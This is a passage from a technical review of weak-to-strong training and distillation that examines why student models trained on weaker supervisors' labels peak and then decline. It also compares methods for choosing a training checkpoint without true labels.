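| Student and benchmark | Teacher | Student at start | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | First dip | Remedy |
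|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 80.0 | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 34.1 | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 42.4 | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 68.9 | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 88.9 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 38.0 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 44.3 | 48.1 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 61.1 | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 48.3 | 61.7 |

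The best checkpoint beat the last by 4.6 percentage points on average, but the researchers chose it by its test results, so this gain is subject to the same bias as before. Stopping at the first dip gained only about 2 points on average. The results ranged from a gain of 9.1 points to a loss of 5.6, and in three of the six settings the student did better by training to the end. The largest loss was on ScienceWorld with Gemma, where the first dip was temporary and the last checkpoint tied for best. The student never overtook its teacher in that setting.

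Even this stopping rule requires knowing whether the student completed each task, so it is closer to stopping on true labels than on weak ones.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects. Training corrects decisions the student gets wrong and the teacher gets right, but it also erodes good decisions the teacher would not have made. If the student gives a token probability p and the teacher gives it q, the gradient on that token's score is p − q. When p is larger than q, training lowers the score, even if the choice worked. Soft weak labels have the same effect on a weak-to-strong student.

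In one ALFWorld task, the student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Its probability of going to the microwave was below 0.0001 at first but rose to 0.87 after 15 updates, and the student completed the task. Over the same updates, its probability of taking the correct next action, heating the apple, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave that action a probability of only 0.076. At that point the gain on the first action mattered more than the loss on the second, but training kept pushing the second probability down.

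A simple model shows how this produces a peak. A task requires two correct decisions, and the student makes them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, so its success rate is p₁p₂. Each probability moves towards the teacher's at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

where λᵢ sets the speed. Suppose the teacher makes each decision correctly with probability 0.83, which gives it a success rate of 68.9%. The student starts at 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second, and λ is 40 times larger for the second. Its success rate climbs from 9.9% to 82.0%, while it has repaired its weakness and still has most of its strength, and then sinks to the teacher's 68.9%. The mismatch between student and teacher shrinks throughout, just as it does in the random feature networks, so it gives no warning of the peak.

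The researchers also compared the students' peak and final checkpoints to see where the losses occurred, a comparison that the weak-to-strong studies mostly lack. On ALFWorld tasks that the teacher usually fails, both students succeeded 57.4% of the time at their peak, but by the end the Qwen student had fallen to 30.9% and the Gemma student to 38.8%. On tasks that the teacher usually solves, the Qwen student hardly changed, from 93.2% to 92.9%, and the Gemma student fell from 94.5% to 89.7%. The larger drop on tasks the teacher usually fails is what one would expect if the students were learning their teachers' mistakes.

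They then looked at 25 tasks that the Qwen student had solved at its peak but failed at the end. In each task, they traced the action whose probability fell most. In 22 of them, that probability had halved within five updates of the peak. The researchers picked these actions after the fact, so the result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove that the drop in probability caused the failures.

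Success also peaked at different times for different kinds of task. With Gemma, success on tasks that involve examining an object peaked at update 15 and then fell from 74.2% to 28.0%. Success on cleaning tasks peaked at update 25, while success on cooling and heating tasks peaked at update 30 and then stayed level. No single checkpoint could keep all of these gains. The same conflict arises in the random feature networks when the target has several components.

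The proposed remedy removes the harmful part of the teacher's influence without changing the length of training. When a successful attempt contains an action that the teacher considers less probable than the student does, the method drops the teacher's signal for that action. If the action's probability later falls below 0.5, an extra loss term pushes it back up. The student still learns from the teacher on all other actions.

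With this method, the last checkpoint beat the best checkpoint of ordinary training by 3.8 to 11.5 points in all six settings. On ALFWorld, most of the improvement came from ignoring the teacher on those actions, which raised the final result from 80.7% to 87.8% for Qwen and from 73.7% to 87.0% for Gemma. Simpler changes helped less on ALFWorld with Qwen, where a lower learning rate reached 82.8% and averaging the weights over recent updates reached 80.9%.

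Unlike ordinary distillation, the method uses information about which attempts succeeded. To test whether that explained the gain, Zhong and colleagues used the same information to train the Qwen student by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. This student averaged 60.3% over the three benchmarks, compared with 65.7% for their method and 53.3% for ordinary distillation. The outcome information evidently helped on its own, but it did not account for the whole improvement.

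A weak-to-strong experimenter could not use the remedy in its current form, because nobody can reliably tell which of the student's answers are correct. If the supervisor judged correctness, the remedy would protect the student's answers where the two already agree, but it would not keep the student from copying the supervisor's errors.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies teachers that really are weaker than the student. It warns that direct imitation would limit the student to less capable behaviour and damage general abilities it already has. Its method instead takes two weak models, one better than the other at the target task, applies the difference between them to the student's own base model, and uses the result as the teacher. Because this teacher does not simply reproduce a weaker model's behaviour, there is less need to stop training before the student matches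 it.

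## Setting the stopping point for larger students

A stopping point that suits one student may come too late for a larger one. Burns and colleagues found that a student's true accuracy typically kept rising to the end of training when the student had only a little more pretraining compute than its supervisor. When it had far more, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the first epoch ended. They saw this pattern in both reward modelling and the language datasets. In the same experiments, larger students also repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, so the earlier decline may not mean that they copy mistakes sooner.

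### Stronger students or weaker supervisors

Burns and colleagues colour their training curves by the weak-strong gap. The gap grows when the student gets larger, but also when the supervisor gets smaller. With two supervisors and two students, measured in arbitrary units of compute, the ratios are:

| | Student with 100 units | Student with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with 1 unit | 100 | 1,000 |
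| Supervisor with 10 units | 10 | 100 |

The 10-fold and 1,000-fold pairs share neither a student nor a supervisor. If accuracy falls early in one pair and never in the other, the difference could come from either model. To isolate the effect of the student, an experimenter has to compare pairs in the same row. A companion plot for reward modelling colours the results by supervisor, but it marks only the best and final accuracies, so it can show how much accuracy a student lost but not when.

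A weaker supervisor could by itself make the fall start earlier. It makes more mistakes, so the student trains on examples of each kind of mistake sooner. Its mistakes may also follow simpler patterns, which could be easier to learn. Students learned errors placed on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

The random feature networks of Oliveira and Paquette show the effect of the supervisor separately, because the student in their model is always infinitely wide. For a target with a single component, they give a stopping time that achieves the best possible order of improvement:

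stopping time = [log n + log(1/E)] / rate

Here n is the supervisor's width, E is its error, and the rate is how fast the student learns the target. In the earlier degree-2 example, a supervisor with d⁷ units has an error of about 1/d⁵, so the bracket equals 12 log d. A supervisor with d³ units has an error of about 1/d, so the bracket equals 4 log d, and the stopping time for the same student is a third as long. The weaker supervisor also leaves less room to stop late. The theory has no matching result for student size.

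### Experiments that hold the supervisor fixed

To settle the question, someone would have to train students of several sizes on the same weak labels and report the step at which each peaked. Several studies come close, but none reports that step.

Yao and colleagues (2025) used the same supervisor within each model family and varied the number of epochs. The Pythia students had 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. With 4,000 items in batches of 32, an epoch took 125 steps, so a student that peaked at step 60 would already have been declining by the end of the shortest run. They singled out the largest GPT-2 student for falling below its supervisor. This is the most direct sign that student size alone can make the late fall worse, but it comes from a single model, which may also have memorized individual labels.

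In their 2026 study of pretraining, Yao and colleagues varied the student's strength without changing its size by using students from different points in pretraining. At one level of supervisor performance on a harmlessness task, students from later in pretraining did better, up to a plateau. At the length of fine-tuning they used, the strongest students did not end up worse than slightly weaker ones. But each result comes from a whole fine-tuning run, so the results do not show whether a student had been more accurate partway through.

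*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) covers much longer training. Its students learned to predict text from a teacher's output probabilities, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teacher could outperform it, but only when data was limited. With enough tokens, their error on real text rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent the teacher's function and will reproduce it after seeing the teacher's outputs on enough of the possible inputs. This explains why the student eventually matches the teacher, but not why it can do better with less data.

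The paper does not report how the turning point moves with student size, and its fitted formula can't show this either. The formula sets the student's loss equal to the teacher's loss plus a positive term, so no student in the formula beats its teacher and there is no peak to locate.

EleutherAI's replication used only one pair of models, with a much smaller compute gap than the most extreme pairs of Burns and colleagues. EleutherAI estimates pretraining compute as proportional to the square of a model's parameter count. By that estimate, its 8-billion-parameter student had about 256 times the compute of its 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, whereas compute within the GPT-4 family varies by a factor of about ten million. We therefore can't learn much from this replication about the gaps at which the early falls appeared.

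### Larger students repeat fewer mistakes

The evidence on agreement does separate student size from supervisor size. Burns and colleagues plotted how often students agreed with their supervisor as the students got larger, with a separate line for each supervisor. Larger students consistently agreed less, especially on questions that the supervisor had answered wrongly. The trend held when they compared probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and overall agreement also fell with student size on chess puzzles and in reward modelling.

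They found this surprising, since the larger students had more capacity and were training to imitate the supervisor. They suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. They also cite two distillation studies, from 2018 and 2021, in which models failed to match other models' predictions closely despite having the capacity to do so.

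Other work suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues attribute overfitting in weak-to-strong training to the strong fitting ability of large models, and *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found that higher-capacity models memorize wrong labels faster.

Accuracy may matter more than capacity, though. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) took models with different test accuracies, trained them further on a new set of randomly labelled items, and counted the steps they needed to fit those labels. The accurate model needed far more steps than the inaccurate one. If supervisor errors behave like random labels, a better student should copy them later. But supervisor errors may behave differently, because Merdjanovska and colleagues found that models memorized real labelling errors immediately but memorized simulated random errors only after a delay.

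EleutherAI suggests thinking of this resistance in terms of evidence. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the correct one, because the supervisor's rule fits every label. But pretraining gives the student a strong initial preference for the correct rule, which the labels have to overcome.

### How both findings can hold

A calculation based on EleutherAI's idea shows how a more resistant student could still decline sooner. Suppose each wrong label doubles the odds in favour of the supervisor's rule, while correct labels, which fit both rules, leave the odds unchanged. If a student's starting odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the correct rule, they become even after about 10 wrong labels. For a stronger student with starting odds of 1,000,000 to 1, this takes about 20.

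If the first student's supervisor is wrong on 10% of items, the student sees 10 wrong labels in about 100 items. If the stronger student's supervisor is wrong on 40%, that student sees 20 wrong labels in about 50 items. The pair with the larger gap turns sooner because its supervisor is worse, even though its student is harder to mislead. Real students don't update their beliefs this neatly, but the example shows that the two findings are compatible, because a stronger student can lower agreement while a weaker supervisor brings the fall earlier.

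Both findings could also hold with the same supervisor. The training curves show how far a student's accuracy falls from its peak, while the agreement results show how often it repeats the supervisor's mistakes. A student much more accurate than its supervisor has more accuracy to lose, and can lose some of it while still repeating fewer mistakes than a smaller student does.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 of 1,000 test items, and both students are wrong on 60 of the other 600 throughout:

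| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated at the peak | 280 | 140 |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated at the end | 280 | 200 |
| True accuracy at the peak | 66% | 80% |
| True accuracy at the end | 66% | 74% |
| Same mistakes made by the ceiling model | 240 | 80 |

The smaller student peaks at the end of training. The larger student has fallen 6 points from its peak by then, but it still repeats 80 fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than the smaller student does.

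In the last row, subtracting the mistakes that each ceiling model also makes leaves 40 additional errors for the smaller student and 120 for the larger one. By this measure, the weak labels caused three times as many additional errors in the larger student, even though it agreed with the supervisor less. Part of the decline in agreement that Burns and colleagues found may occur because larger models get more of the hard questions right.

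Lower agreement does not guarantee better results either. In chess, larger students agreed less with a given supervisor but also recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. That share can fall because the ceiling rises with student size, but the accuracy curves also flattened, and some strong students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Those students must have made errors that came neither from their pretraining nor from faithfully copying the supervisor.

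### Whether the agreement runs stopped early

Burns and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they used early stopping. They say in their discussion of agreement that the students did not use it, but they say in their appendix on the language tasks that the weak-to-strong runs stopped according to accuracy on held-out weak labels. They may have used the final checkpoints for the agreement analysis and the stopped ones elsewhere, but they don't say so.

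The fall in agreement with student size probably doesn't depend on how the language students were stopped. Agreement also fell with size among the chess and reward-modelling students, which did not stop early, according to the appendix. If the language students did stop on weak labels, the rule would have kept the checkpoint that agreed most with the supervisor on held-out items. The larger students' lower agreement would then be close to the highest they reached, which would strengthen the finding.

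Whether the language results came from stopped checkpoints matters more for the comparison with the training curves. If they did, they describe students at one point in training and can't show how much those students would have copied by the end. Reward modelling is the better test because both the early fall and the lower agreement appeared there without early stopping.

### Three reasons for an earlier peak

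An earlier peak may only require earlier stopping, or it may mean that the student can no longer gain as much. The two-component example can illustrate the difference. For any pair of learning rates, the student's error at time t is

e^(−2at) + 0.25(1 − e^(−bt))²

where a is the rate for the true component and b the rate for the false one. The following table compares the original with three faster students, all with the same supervisor, whose error is 0.25:

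| Student | a | b | Best time | Lowest error | Error at t = 2.7 | Error below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | From 1.6 to 5.9 |
| Learns both five times faster | 5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.0185 | 0.137 | From 0.31 to 1.2 |
| Learns only the false component faster | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.115 | 0.142 | Never |
| Learns only the true component faster | 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0018 | 0.014 | From 0.30 to 5.9 |

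When the student learns both components five times faster, its error follows the same curve in a fifth of the time. The student can do as well as before, but the stopping window is a fifth as long and closes before the original stopping time. When the student learns only the false component faster, the best stopping time moves much less, but the lowest error is six times higher. Better timing can't undo this increase, because the student now learns the mistakes before it has finished learning the target.

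An experimenter who kept the original stopping time of 2.7 would find almost the same error in these two cases, 0.137 and 0.142, and would need earlier checkpoints to tell them apart. Stopping sooner would nearly eliminate the error in the first case but reduce it only to 0.115 in the second.

The last row shows that an earlier peak can also be a good sign. A student that learns the true component faster peaks sooner, reaches a lower error and has a longer window. If it is stopped at the original time, its error is only slightly above its minimum and still lower than the original student's.

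These rates are made up, so they are not evidence that larger language models behave in any of these ways, and real students could combine all three. An early fall within the first epoch is consistent with a student that learns everything faster or one that learns mistakes especially quickly.

### Carrying a stopping point over to a larger student

A stopping point tuned on a small student may be too late for a much larger one. If accuracy keeps rising when the weak-strong gap is small, an experimenter who tunes on a small student will choose the last step, or even train for longer. By then, a much larger student's accuracy may already be falling. Burns and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods on the language tasks using only smaller models, as many experimenters with expensive models have to. Some of the late decline in their largest students could come from settings that did not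 suit those students, although they did not test this.

It may help to run pilots with several student sizes on the same weak labels. If the window opens and closes earlier with each larger student, the experimenter should expect it to move again for the full-size student. If no pilot shows a peak, that is only weak evidence about a student many times larger. Using a weaker supervisor would be an easy way to create a large gap between supervisor and student, but it would also change the number and kind of mistakes in the labels, so the result might not apply to the real ones.

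The pilots should record the best step and also where the useful window begins and ends. When the peak is flat, noise in the test can move the measured best step a long way. In the original example, the error stays below 0.05 while training time almost quadruples, so with a small test set the checkpoint that scores best could fall almost anywhere in that range.

Evenly spaced checkpoints are a poor way to find a window that may come early. In the example, tests at times 1, 2, 3 and so on put four tests in the original student's window but only one in the window of the student that learns everything five times faster. Spacing the tests by a constant ratio avoids this. If each test comes at 1.4 times the time of the previous one, three or four tests should fall in each window, because both windows have the same ratio of end to beginning.

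An epoch on the chess training set takes about 1,560 steps, so a schedule with that ratio starting at step 10 needs about 16 tests. Nine of them fall in the first tenth of the epoch, compared with only one if the 16 tests were evenly spaced. Once the window is roughly known, a second run can add tests around it.

The right step count also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. In a simple gradient-descent model, 500 steps at twice the learning rate make about as much progress as 1,000 steps at the original rate. The optimizers used for language models follow this rule only loosely, but the rule is still a reason not to copy a step count between students with different learning rates. Many runs also reduce the learning rate on a schedule tied to their planned length, so the student at the end of a 500-step run can be quite different from the student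 at step 500 of a 5,000-step run.

### Models that imitate people well

The limited copying in these experiments may not carry over to models that are far more capable than their human supervisors and have learned to predict what people write. Burns and colleagues worry that such a model could learn to output what a person would say instead of its own best answer. Earlier theoretical work on alignment calls this failure the human simulator.

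They conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating its supervisor's labels will generalize less well. In the two-component example, that student would learn the false component faster than the other student and the true component at the same speed. Stopping earlier would help it somewhat, but its best result would still be worse than the other student's.

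Larger students tend to agree less with their supervisors, but this trend could therefore reverse when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues propose having third-grade children supervise today's strongest models to see whether the results resemble those with model supervisors. If the experimenters also trained the same student on equally accurate labels from a small language model, and tested both runs often from the first steps, they could see whether human mistakes make the peak earlier or lower.

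## Choosing a checkpoint without true labels

The supervisor's labels are always available, but ranking checkpoints by their agreement with those labels is reliable only if the student can't predict the supervisor's errors. A few dozen correct labels on the items where two checkpoints disagree are often enough to choose between them. Some stopping rules that use no held-out labels have worked well on image classifiers, but those tests didn't involve labels from a weaker model.

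### Accuracy on the supervisor's labels

Burns et al. and EleutherAI both used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training. Scores on these labels measure how closely the student matches its supervisor, but a closer match is good only where the supervisor is correct.

For a yes-or-no task, let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the student matches, and w the share of its wrong answers that the student matches. Then

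true accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − w)

weak-label accuracy = ac + (1 − a)w

On items where the supervisor is wrong, the student is right only if it disagrees, so w lowers true accuracy and raises weak-label accuracy by the same amount. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items:

| Checkpoint | c | w | True accuracy | Weak-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.40 | 81% | 75% |
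| Late | 0.95 | 0.70 | 75.5% | 87.5% |

Between the two checkpoints, the student learned a few more of the supervisor's correct answers and many more of its mistakes. An experimenter who used weak labels to decide when to stop would keep the late checkpoint and lose 5.5 points of true accuracy. True accuracy falls whenever (1 − a)w increases by more than ac. This is less likely with a more accurate supervisor, because its mistakes have less weight in both formulas.

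A student with high weak-label accuracy also has a true accuracy close to the supervisor's, because the two accuracies can differ by at most the share of items on which the student and supervisor disagree. The late checkpoint disagrees with the supervisor on 12.5% of items, so its true accuracy is within 12.5 points of the supervisor's 70%, or between 57.5% and 82.5%. The early checkpoint disagrees on 25%, so its true accuracy is between 45% and 95%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest agreement therefore rules out large gains over the supervisor as well as large losses.

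If the supervisor's errors are random, c equals the student's true accuracy and w equals one minus its true accuracy. The second formula then reduces to the earlier result for random flips, written in terms of accuracy:

weak-label accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × true accuracy

The rule then picks the most accurate checkpoint if a is above one half, but differences in accuracy between checkpoints look smaller on the weak labels. With a at 0.7, a 5.5-point difference in true accuracy becomes 2.2 points, and detecting it takes about six times as many held-out items. It is usually easy to get that many weak labels.

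The formula also gives a test for whether the student can predict some of the supervisor's errors. If the errors were random, even a perfect student would match only a fraction *a* of the weak labels, so a student that matches clearly more than that on new items must be predicting some of them. The early checkpoint above exceeds this limit, at 75% against 70%, even though it is the better one to keep, so the test can show that weak-label accuracy is unreliable but not when to stop training.

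Stopping on weak labels can still be better than not stopping. It seems to have been better in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues, although PGR was about 10 points lower than with stopping on true labels.

### Between random and systematic errors

Real errors are rarely purely random, so it matters which kinds of error the rule covers. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, studied early stopping using held-out labels with the same kind of errors as the training labels. They extended the formula to any number of classes and proved that its guarantee holds only for errors that fit the formula. For any other pattern of errors, there is some set of models in which the model that scores best on the noisy labels isn't the most accurate.

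*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) reaches a more encouraging result for errors whose rate depends only on the correct class. If examples of each class receive the correct label more often than any particular wrong one, a classifier that maximizes accuracy on the noisy labels also maximizes true accuracy. The two results are compatible because this one concerns the best of all possible classifiers, which is unlikely to be among an experimenter's checkpoints.

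Suppose half the items are "yes" and half are "no", and the supervisor turns 40% of the yes items into no at random but makes no other errors. A flawless student would match 80% of its labels, more than any other student could. Now compare two imperfect checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Right on yes items | Right on no items | True accuracy | Weak-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 69.5% |
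| B | 70% | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Checkpoint B agrees better with the weak labels because it labels more items "no", as the supervisor does. An experimenter who knows roughly what fraction of items are truly "yes" could detect this drift by comparing how often the student and the supervisor label items "yes".

The rule did well in Toner and Storkey's experiments, although they had expected it to do poorly when label errors were not random. They trained neural networks on ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions, and stopped a run when accuracy on the noisy held-out labels had not improved for ten epochs. In 93% of the settings, this did at least as well as stopping on correct labels, or was within the margin of error. On MNIST with random errors and ordinary cross-entropy, the stopped network reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 34.2% for one that trained to the end.

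The 93% is somewhat generous, because each setting had only three runs and results count as a match whenever their margins overlap, even if the margins are wide. On one set of handwritten letters and digits, stopping on noisy labels gave an average of 53.9% with a standard deviation of 27.9, compared with 75.1% for stopping on correct labels. This counts as a match, but a single run stopped on noisy labels could have scored far lower than one stopped on correct labels.

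All of these experiments also relied on a condition that weak supervisors break. Toner and Storkey call noise class-preserving if the correct label remains the most likely one for every input. As soon as they raised the noise enough to break this condition, the two stopping rules gave different results. A trained supervisor always gives the same input the same label, so wherever it is wrong, the wrong label is the most likely one. The condition can still hold approximately if the student can't distinguish those inputs from similar ones that the supervisor labels correctly.

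The rule can also fail with other kinds of model. Toner and Storkey used it to choose the depth of a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests to the input. With 42% of labels moved to a neighbouring class, the depth that scored best on noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. But a neural network trained on the same data reached its highest accuracy on noisy and true labels at almost the same time.

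On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent errors, networks trained to the end beat the stopped ones with all six loss functions, by almost 8 points in one case, even when the stopping rule used correct labels. Accuracy probably stalled for the rule's ten-epoch waiting period and then improved in the networks that kept training. If resources allow, an experimenter should finish the run and choose among the saved checkpoints afterwards.

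### A small set of correct labels

Correct labels are the direct remedy, and comparing two checkpoints takes fewer of them than one might expect. If two checkpoints disagree on a share d of items and differ in accuracy by δ, then the measured difference on n items has a standard error of

√((d − δ²) / n)

To make a 3-point difference equal to two standard errors when the checkpoints disagree on 10% of items, an experimenter needs

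n = 4 × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 440

Testing each checkpoint on a separate sample would take about 1,400 labels per checkpoint at an accuracy near 80%.

The experimenter can reduce the work much further by running both checkpoints on the 440 items before anyone labels them. The checkpoints will disagree on about 44 items, and only those need correct labels. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one checkpoint is right each time they disagree. If the better checkpoint really is 3 points ahead, it should be right on about 29 of the 44 and the other on about 15.

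| Difference in accuracy | Items on which they disagree | Items to run | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% | 156 | 16 |
| 3 points | 10% | 440 | 44 |
| 3 points | 20% | 885 | 177 |
| 1.5 points | 10% | 1,774 | 177 |

These numbers are minimums, because if the true difference is exactly 3 points, the measured difference will fall below two standard errors about half the time. Doubling the sample raises the chance of detecting the difference to four in five. Labels on disagreements show only which checkpoint is better and by how much, so estimating either checkpoint's accuracy still requires a random sample.

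In the example with a 70% accurate supervisor, the early and late checkpoints differ in accuracy by 5.5 points and must disagree on at least 12.5% of items. If they disagree on exactly 12.5%, 160 items are enough, and only the 20 or so on which they disagree need labels. On all 20, the student switched to the supervisor's answer between the two checkpoints, so the labeller only has to count the mistaken switches. There would be about 14, a sign that training had gone on too long.

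Comparing many checkpoints reintroduces the bias towards lucky ones, and the same correct labels become less trustworthy each time the experimenter uses them to choose. Burns and colleagues evaluated against true labels many times while developing their methods, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process. After a trusted set has guided dozens of decisions, the experimenter needs a new one for the final measurement.

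### Using the correct labels for training instead

If correct labels exist, the experimenter could train the student on them and perhaps do without the supervisor. This objection is serious for a strong student, which may need very few examples to understand a task. Burns and colleagues tested prompts containing five correctly labelled examples on seven of their language tasks. For the largest models, these prompts were competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. For anyone with 440 correct labels, such a prompt is worth trying before building a weak-to-strong pipeline.

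The best response is to test the correct labels both for choosing a checkpoint and for teaching the student directly. The experimenter can give half of them to a second copy of the student, as training data or in a prompt, and compare that copy with the early-stopped student on the other half. If the second copy does better, there is no reason to keep the early-stopped student. If it does worse, the correct labels were more useful for choosing a checkpoint.

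Some correct labels have to be kept out of training in either case. A student trained on all of them might be better, but nobody could tell, because weak labels can't be used to check whether it has started to copy the supervisor's errors. Labelling only the examples on which two checkpoints disagree also weakens the objection that the labels should be used for training, since 44 labels may be enough to choose between the checkpoints but are a small training set for a task on which a five-example prompt fails.

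### Items that nobody can label

The objection doesn't apply when people can't label the difficult items, but the trusted set is then much less useful. It contains only items that people find easy, and the supervisor probably mislabels few of those, especially if the supervisor is a person.

In the extreme case, the supervisor is right on every item in the trusted set. The student's accuracy on that set is then simply c, which is 90% for the early checkpoint and 95% for the late one. The correct labels would lead the experimenter to keep the worse checkpoint, just as the weak labels did. If a share h of the trusted items are ones the supervisor gets wrong, the two scores are

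early: 0.90(1 − h) + 0.60h

late: 0.95(1 − h) + 0.30h

The early checkpoint scores higher only if h is above one in seven. The supervisor is wrong on 30% of all items, so a trusted set can underrepresent its mistakes by about half before the choice reverses. That margin would be smaller if c improved more or copying increased less.

Adding more easy items does not help, because it only increases confidence in the wrong answer. A few hard items are more valuable, though their labels are difficult to obtain. The labels might come from a panel of experts who spend days on each question, or from events that later show who was right. If neither is possible, the experimenter can only find the best stopping point on a related task with known answers and hope that it transfers. EleutherAI concludes from its mixed results that someone has to verify whether a student has generalized as intended, and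 that this requires a signal more reliable than naive human supervision.

### Watching the predictions change

Some stopping rules use only the training run. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) propose one called Label Wave in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*. After each epoch, it counts the training items whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, and averages that count over the last few epochs. The experimenter keeps the checkpoint at which the average reaches its first minimum. The count uses only the predictions, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which labels are wrong.

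While a network learns the shared pattern, its predictions settle and the count falls. When it starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions on similar items are disturbed and the count rises. In one run, after test accuracy had peaked, the network could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labelled training items consistently over eight epochs. The count falls again once the network has memorized most of the labels, so the rule uses the first minimum.

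Yuan and colleagues compared the chosen checkpoint with the best one in the run, as measured on correct test labels:

| Data | Source of the errors | Best checkpoint | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random, 40% | 79.99% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated, dependent on the image, 40% | 77.69% | 76.81% |
| CIFAR-10N | Human labellers, about 40% | 76.23% | 75.98% |
| Clothing1M | Text around shopping photographs | 70.56% | 70.12% |
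| NEWS (articles sorted by topic) | Added to the labels | 42.58% | 42.06% |

The accuracy reported for Label Wave differed from that of the best checkpoint by less than 1 point in every setting. In two settings it was higher, which is impossible within a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much.

Label Wave also beat stopping on held-out noisy labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy, while stopping on held-out labels reached 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Much of that advantage comes from having more training data, since Label Wave holds nothing out. The extra data matters less in weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor can label any additional inputs the experimenter has.

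The tests include human errors, which are at least partly systematic, but not labels from a smaller model or fine-tuning a large language model. A student might learn its supervisor's systematic errors smoothly, without the disturbance that the rule is meant to detect. In the two-component example from the random feature networks, the student's function changes more and more slowly throughout training, even while it copies the false component, so a rule that stops training when the changes increase would never take effect.

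The same can happen with yes-or-no predictions. In the worked example, at least 12.5% of answers change between the early and late checkpoints. If those changes are spread evenly over ten intermediate checkpoints, only about 1.25% of answers change each time, and the count never rises. Yuan and colleagues say that the rule may find no stopping point when there is little or no label noise or when training includes strong protection against overfitting. They add that stopping early may be unnecessary in those cases, but this does not apply to a student that copies errors smoothly.

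When the rule is applied to a language model, the learning rate and the spacing of checkpoints can also affect the count of changed predictions. Yuan and colleagues used a constant learning rate in their basic runs, but many fine-tuning runs lower it as they go. Smaller updates change fewer predictions, which can hide a rise in the count. Spacing checkpoints by a constant ratio raises the later counts, because those checkpoints are further apart and more predictions have time to change between them. The experimenter should compare checkpoints the same number of steps apart and look at the count alongside the learning rate.

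### Stopping some layers sooner

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, argue that a single stopping point does not suit a whole network. They trained networks on noisy labels for different numbers of epochs, froze the layers up to a given depth, and retrained the rest on correct labels to test the frozen layers. The layers nearest the output reached their best after fewer epochs than the earlier layers, and then deteriorated more.

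On CIFAR-10, progressive early stopping first trains the whole network for 25 epochs. It then resets the later layers and trains them for 7 epochs with the earlier ones frozen, and finally does the same with the output layer for 5 epochs. Compared with stopping the whole network at once, this raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9% with 50% random errors, and from 74.7% to 77.1% with 40% errors that depended on the image. When 45% of labels were moved to a neighbouring class, average accuracy rose from 60.6% to 62.4%, but results varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain.

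The method needs no held-out labels while it runs because the numbers of epochs are fixed in advance. But Bai and colleagues name the extra tuning needed to choose those numbers as the method's main limitation, and Toner and Storkey point out that it is unclear how to set them without clean data. The method would also need changes for a pretrained student, because resetting its later layers would discard some of what it learned in pretraining.

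### Fixed budgets and the lowest loss

The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of epochs, which is safe if the useful window is wide and the experimenter knows roughly where it lies. The experimenter has to learn this from similar runs, and it may not carry over even between tasks in the same study. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned small language models to act as agents, using demonstrations from stronger models. On HotpotQA, where the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions, the best checkpoints of the runs trained on full demonstrations fell between epochs 2 and 7. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, all the selected checkpoints fell between epochs 5 and 8. Training for one epoch, which was too long for some of Burns and colleagues' reward models, would have been much too short here.

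In the HotpotQA runs, the lowest loss was an even worse guide to the best checkpoint. The researchers measured loss on the stronger model's demonstrations for 818 held-out tasks, and success on 3,000 other questions with known answers. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the best checkpoint in all 11 came from epoch 3 or later. Stopping at the lowest loss would have left success 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, with a median gap of 3.9. The paper cites two earlier studies of language-model fine-tuning with similar findings.

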